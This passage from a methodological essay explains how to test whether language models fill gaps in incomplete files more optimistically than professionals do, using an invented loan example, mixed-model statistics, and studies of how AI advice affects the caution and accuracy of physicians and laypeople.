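| | Incomplete but determinable | 81% | 81% | 62% |

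GPT-5.2 was much better at recognising undeterminable cases than its default answers suggested. When encouraged to decline, Llama did so more often, but it also declined more cases that it could have settled.

The instructions should vary for professionals as well as for models. Half the loan officers could work with the bank's written policy on missing documents and half without it, and the models could be split the same way. This would show how much of the difference between models and professionals comes from the policy.

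Watanabe and colleagues didn't test any physicians, reasoning that human performance on such clear-cut cases is "theoretically 100%". This assumed score can't support the popular claim, which is about what professionals actually do, though it may be accurate for a rested physician with the scoring table at hand.

### What to record

Professionals' ratings may not predict their decisions. Wodziński and colleagues asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models about fictional people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. The participants rated how well each person functioned, then decided whether the person needed long-term care or assistance, a question from Poland's official disability assessments. Neither the experts' nor the models' ratings were significantly related to their decisions. The study could have missed a modest relationship because it had so few participants, but an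 evaluator still shouldn't infer one answer from the other.

The models and the physicians granted support less often than the psychologists did, so a comparison of "models" with "professionals" would have depended on which profession the researchers recruited. Asking the judges how cautious they are can't replace observing their decisions. The models described themselves as much more intellectually humble than the experts did, but these self-descriptions were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

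Evaluators should keep a separate record of the assumptions a model states. Watanabe and colleagues examined 125 wrong answers given with step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact, and in another 18 it had treated the gap as a reason to decline or to choose the more serious category. This is strong evidence of gap-filling, but the researchers didn't report how many of the 102 assumed values were reassuring. To test whether such assumptions are too optimistic, an evaluator would compare the share that are reassuring with the share of complete files in which the fact really was reassuring.

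A test that measures only accuracy can favor optimism. Vera Zúñiga compared several ways of calculating clinical scores from incomplete notes. In two, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes and a program made the decision. The program treated missing findings as normal in one method, and in the other it asked about any finding that could change the patient's category. A third method left everything to Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the results when the program answering questions was sometimes wrong or unable to help.

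| Method | Accuracy | Answered too early | Risk category too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat missing findings as normal | 88.0% | 38.7% | 8.4% |
| Ask about findings that could change the category | 87.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Leave it to Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

The method that assumed all missing information was favorable had the highest accuracy of the three, but it also put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. This problem could not be seen from accuracy alone because abstentions counted as errors. The method rarely asked questions, so it rarely reached one that nobody could answer and rarely had to abstain.

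Opus 5.5 rarely erred on the optimistic side, which is evidence against the popular claim, at least for one recent model that was allowed to ask questions. But it had a list of all the findings each score requires, so the gaps were easy to spot. The figures for low-risk categories also count abstaining as choosing the highest-risk category, which makes abstaining look safe.

These measures together show which way a judge leans:

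- *b*(*k*), the average lean towards a good outcome, as defined earlier
- the rate of false reassurance and the rate of false alarms, each as a share of the cases where that mistake was possible
- the average cost of the judge's decisions, minus the cost of the reference decisions

The first measures belief and the other two measure action.

A form with a separate box for each answer removes most of the need for an LLM judge, but free text still requires one or a human reader. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, planned to have GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 identify typed answers that amounted to "I don't know". Both models proved unreliable, so two of the researchers classified the answers by hand. In Gringras's study, by contrast, the main LLM judge agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed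 with one another on a sample of 100 answers. Since an LLM judge may miss the same gaps as the model it grades, an evaluator should check its agreement with human graders separately for complete and incomplete cases.

### A worked example with loans

Suppose a bank lends to people about whom it knows two things, whether they have a steady income and whether they have missed payments before. (All the numbers are invented.)

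| Steady income | Missed payments | Share of applicants | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 20% |
| No | No | 20% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 30% | 30% |

The bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, so it should lend when the chance of default is below 10%. When the files are complete, it should therefore approve the 60% of applicants who have never missed a payment.

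Now the evaluator removes the payment history at random, which is half the facts. Among applicants with a steady income, the chance of default is

(40 × 2% + 10 × 20%) / 50 = 5.6%,

and among the others it is

(20 × 8% + 30 × 30%) / 50 = 21.2%.

The bank should now approve everyone with a steady income and nobody else, which is 50% of applicants. Suppose the test produces these approval rates:

| | Full files | Half the facts removed |
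|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 66% |
| Experts | 60% | 35% |
| Reference answer | 60% | 50% |

With full files, the model approves 10 points more applicants than the experts do. No information is missing, so this gap is leniency. With half the facts removed, the gap is 31 points. The extra 21 points are the difference in how the two respond to missing information:

(66 − 35) − (70 − 60) = 21.

Comparing each group with the reference answer shows how much it contributes to the 21-point difference. The model goes from 10 points too high to 16 points too high, which accounts for 6 of the 21 points. The experts go from exactly right to 15 points too low, which accounts for the other 15. The asymmetry is real, but neither group ends up right. The model's approvals fell by 4 points when they should have fallen by 10, so the drop isn't a sign of caution.

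The two errors are about the same size but cost the bank different amounts. Lending to an applicant without a steady income loses an average of $1,120, and refusing one with a steady income gives up an average of $440. If all the mistakes are of these kinds, the model's 16 extra approvals per 100 applicants cost the bank $17,920, while the experts' 15 extra refusals cost it only $6,600. These figures don't include any losses to the refused applicants.

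Approval rates also don't show why the model or the experts made their decisions. If the model estimates a 9% chance of default for people without a steady income, it is optimistic. If it estimates 21% and approves them anyway, its estimate is sound but its decision doesn't account for the costs. Similarly, experts who refuse applicants with a steady income may be pessimistic and expect 12% of them to default, or they may correctly estimate 5.6% and refuse because they dislike lending on an incomplete file.

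Having less information can justify more approvals. If a default cost the bank only $5,000, it should lend when the chance of default is below 16.7%. The right approval rates would still be 60% with full files and 50% without the payment history. But with no facts at all, the bank would estimate a 13.4% chance of default for every applicant, which is below the cutoff, so it should lend to all of them. An evaluator who scored any fall in approvals as good judgement would wrongly mark down the decision to approve everyone.

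### Cases, people and runs

To find out whether a 21-point difference could be chance, an evaluator can fit a statistical model of this form:

log-odds of approval = α + β*M* + γ*H* + δ(*M* × *H*) + *u* + *v*.

*M* is 1 when the judge is a language model and 0 when it is a person. *H* is 1 when half the facts are missing and 0 when the file is full. β then measures how much more lenient the model is than the experts when files are full, γ measures how the experts respond to missing facts, and δ measures how much the model's response differs from theirs. This is a *mixed model*, in which the terms *u* and *v* allow some cases to be easier to approve and some judges to be more generous.

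Judges and cases may also differ in how much a gap affects them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore suggests considering extra terms that let the effect of an experimental condition vary. Leaving these terms out can make δ look more certain than it is.

In the loan example, if we ignore *u* and *v*, removing half the facts multiplies the experts' odds of approval by 0.36 and the model's by 0.83. The model's multiplier is about 2.3 times the experts', so δ is 0.84.

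Two groups' changes can differ in percentage points but be the same in odds. If one group's approvals fall from 90% to 80% and another's from 60% to 40%, the second group's fall is 10 points larger, but both groups' odds shrink by the same factor of 2.25. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the data. For a bank, percentage points are probably the better choice because each point corresponds to a number of loans, and the evaluator can calculate the point changes from the fitted model.

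The most common mistake is to treat every run of a model as a new participant, when repeated runs are more like asking one physician the same question many times. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that this mistake inflates the effective sample size and makes the results look too precise. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers asked 12 models to make the same clinical decisions ten times each. For 11 of the models, the typical case got the same decision all ten times, while physicians typically split about 72 to 28 on such cases.

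More runs also can't make up for a shortage of cases. Suppose an evaluator measures how much a model's estimate changes when a fact is missing. The change varies between cases with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and between runs of the same case with one of 20. With *N* cases and *R* runs of each, the standard error of the average is

√(30²/*N* + 20²/(*N* × *R*)).

| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error |
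|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 5.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 4.8 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 160 | 1 | 2.9 points |

Running each case ten times reduces the standard error a little, and running it a thousand times reduces it hardly any further. Using four times as many cases halves the error. An evaluator who treated 40 cases with 1,000 runs each as 40,000 independent answers would underestimate the standard error, putting it at 0.2 points.

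The best mix of questions and repeated runs depends on how much results vary between questions and between runs of the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a set of models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles. On puzzles about simple tables, results varied less when a model repeated a question but more from one question to another. On logic puzzles it was the reverse, so extra runs would be more useful there.

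Wilcox and colleagues handled repeated runs well in the Arctic test. They estimated uncertainty by drawing 10,000 random samples of their questions, keeping both versions and all three runs of each question together so that runs of one question weren't counted as separate questions. An evaluator comparing people and models would need to resample the people too.

The right unit also depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain, but a bank needs them because next month's applicants won't be among the test cases. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes a similar point about models. To draw conclusions about capable models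 in general, the evaluator has to treat the tested models as a sample, and five is a small sample. Repeated runs also don't average out the effect of a particular wording, so the evaluator should use several wordings rather than more runs of one.

### Results that would refute the claim

Before collecting data, the evaluator should state how large a difference would matter, such as 5 percentage points. If the extra gap were 1 point, with a 95% interval from −3 to 4, the third statement in the claim would be false for those cases, because professionals and models would respond to missing facts in nearly the same way. An interval from −10 to 30 would not refute the statement, because a "non-significant" result often means only that the test was too small.

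Either of the other two statements can be false on its own. If the model in the loan example had approved 60% of applicants when half the facts were removed, it would have been 10 points too high at both levels of information. The model would still be lenient, but the first statement would be false and the whole difference would come from the experts. If the experts had approved 50%, the second statement would be false, because their approvals would have fallen only as much as the evidence justified.

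Optimism would also be the wrong explanation if the model leaned towards approval when the missing fact was usually good news and towards refusal when it was usually bad news. This would mean the model fills in the most likely value.

Evaluators should register these criteria in advance, because they can easily rerun models and may be tempted to try prompts until one produces optimism.

### Professionals who see a model's answer

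Many professionals now see a model's answer as they work, so their caution when working alone may be a poor guide to their decisions in practice. Marcoccia and colleagues tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to say "I don't know". In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. Some could consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

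In the experiments with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
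| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: same, with reminders of the stakes and no confidence ratings | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the second experiment, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it. Money made people consult the AI less often, and those with access to it gave more right answers. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

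The drop may have been sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time has good reason to use its answer. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually correct. Their evidence better supports the conclusion that people couldn't tell when the advice was bad, and that it left them feeling sure.

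People without AI weren't especially cautious either. In the conditions with money at stake, an answer paid off on average only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the published rates, about 42% to 46% of the answers people chose to give without AI were right, so on average they lost money by answering. With AI, about 15% to 17% were right.

In the second experiment, people without AI declined much less often than in the other experiments, and the researchers suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged guessing. An evaluator should therefore ask only some of the judges for probabilities and check whether the rest decide differently.

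Those participants were members of the public answering film trivia, but trials with doctors also found that wrong advice does harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. But no group worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

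Experience offers only some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were single categories, and a language model's fluent explanation might be more or less persuasive.

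Explanations and sources don't reliably help doctors spot bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

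Chanda and colleagues also looked at cases in which the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported it kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the misleading sources may have come with harder questions. Still, a source that seems to support a wrong answer could easily lead a cautious physician to give up a correct one.

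A warning can restore some of the lost accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

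All of these medical trials measured accuracy, but none measured whether advice makes doctors less willing to order a missing test or to hold off on a decision. An evaluator can test this by giving professionals the same incomplete file and randomly assigning them to work alone or with the model's real answer to it. In Chanda and colleagues' design, where each person answers alone first, the evaluator can see who changes their mind, but people may stick to an answer they have already given. Separate groups avoid that problem but need more participants.

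Advice could also make professionals less cautious and better at the same time. In the loan example, experts working alone approved 35% of the applicants with half-empty files and the model approved 66%. If the experts moved halfway towards the model, they would approve about 50%, which is the right rate. The evaluator would still have to check whether the extra approvals went to people with a steady income.
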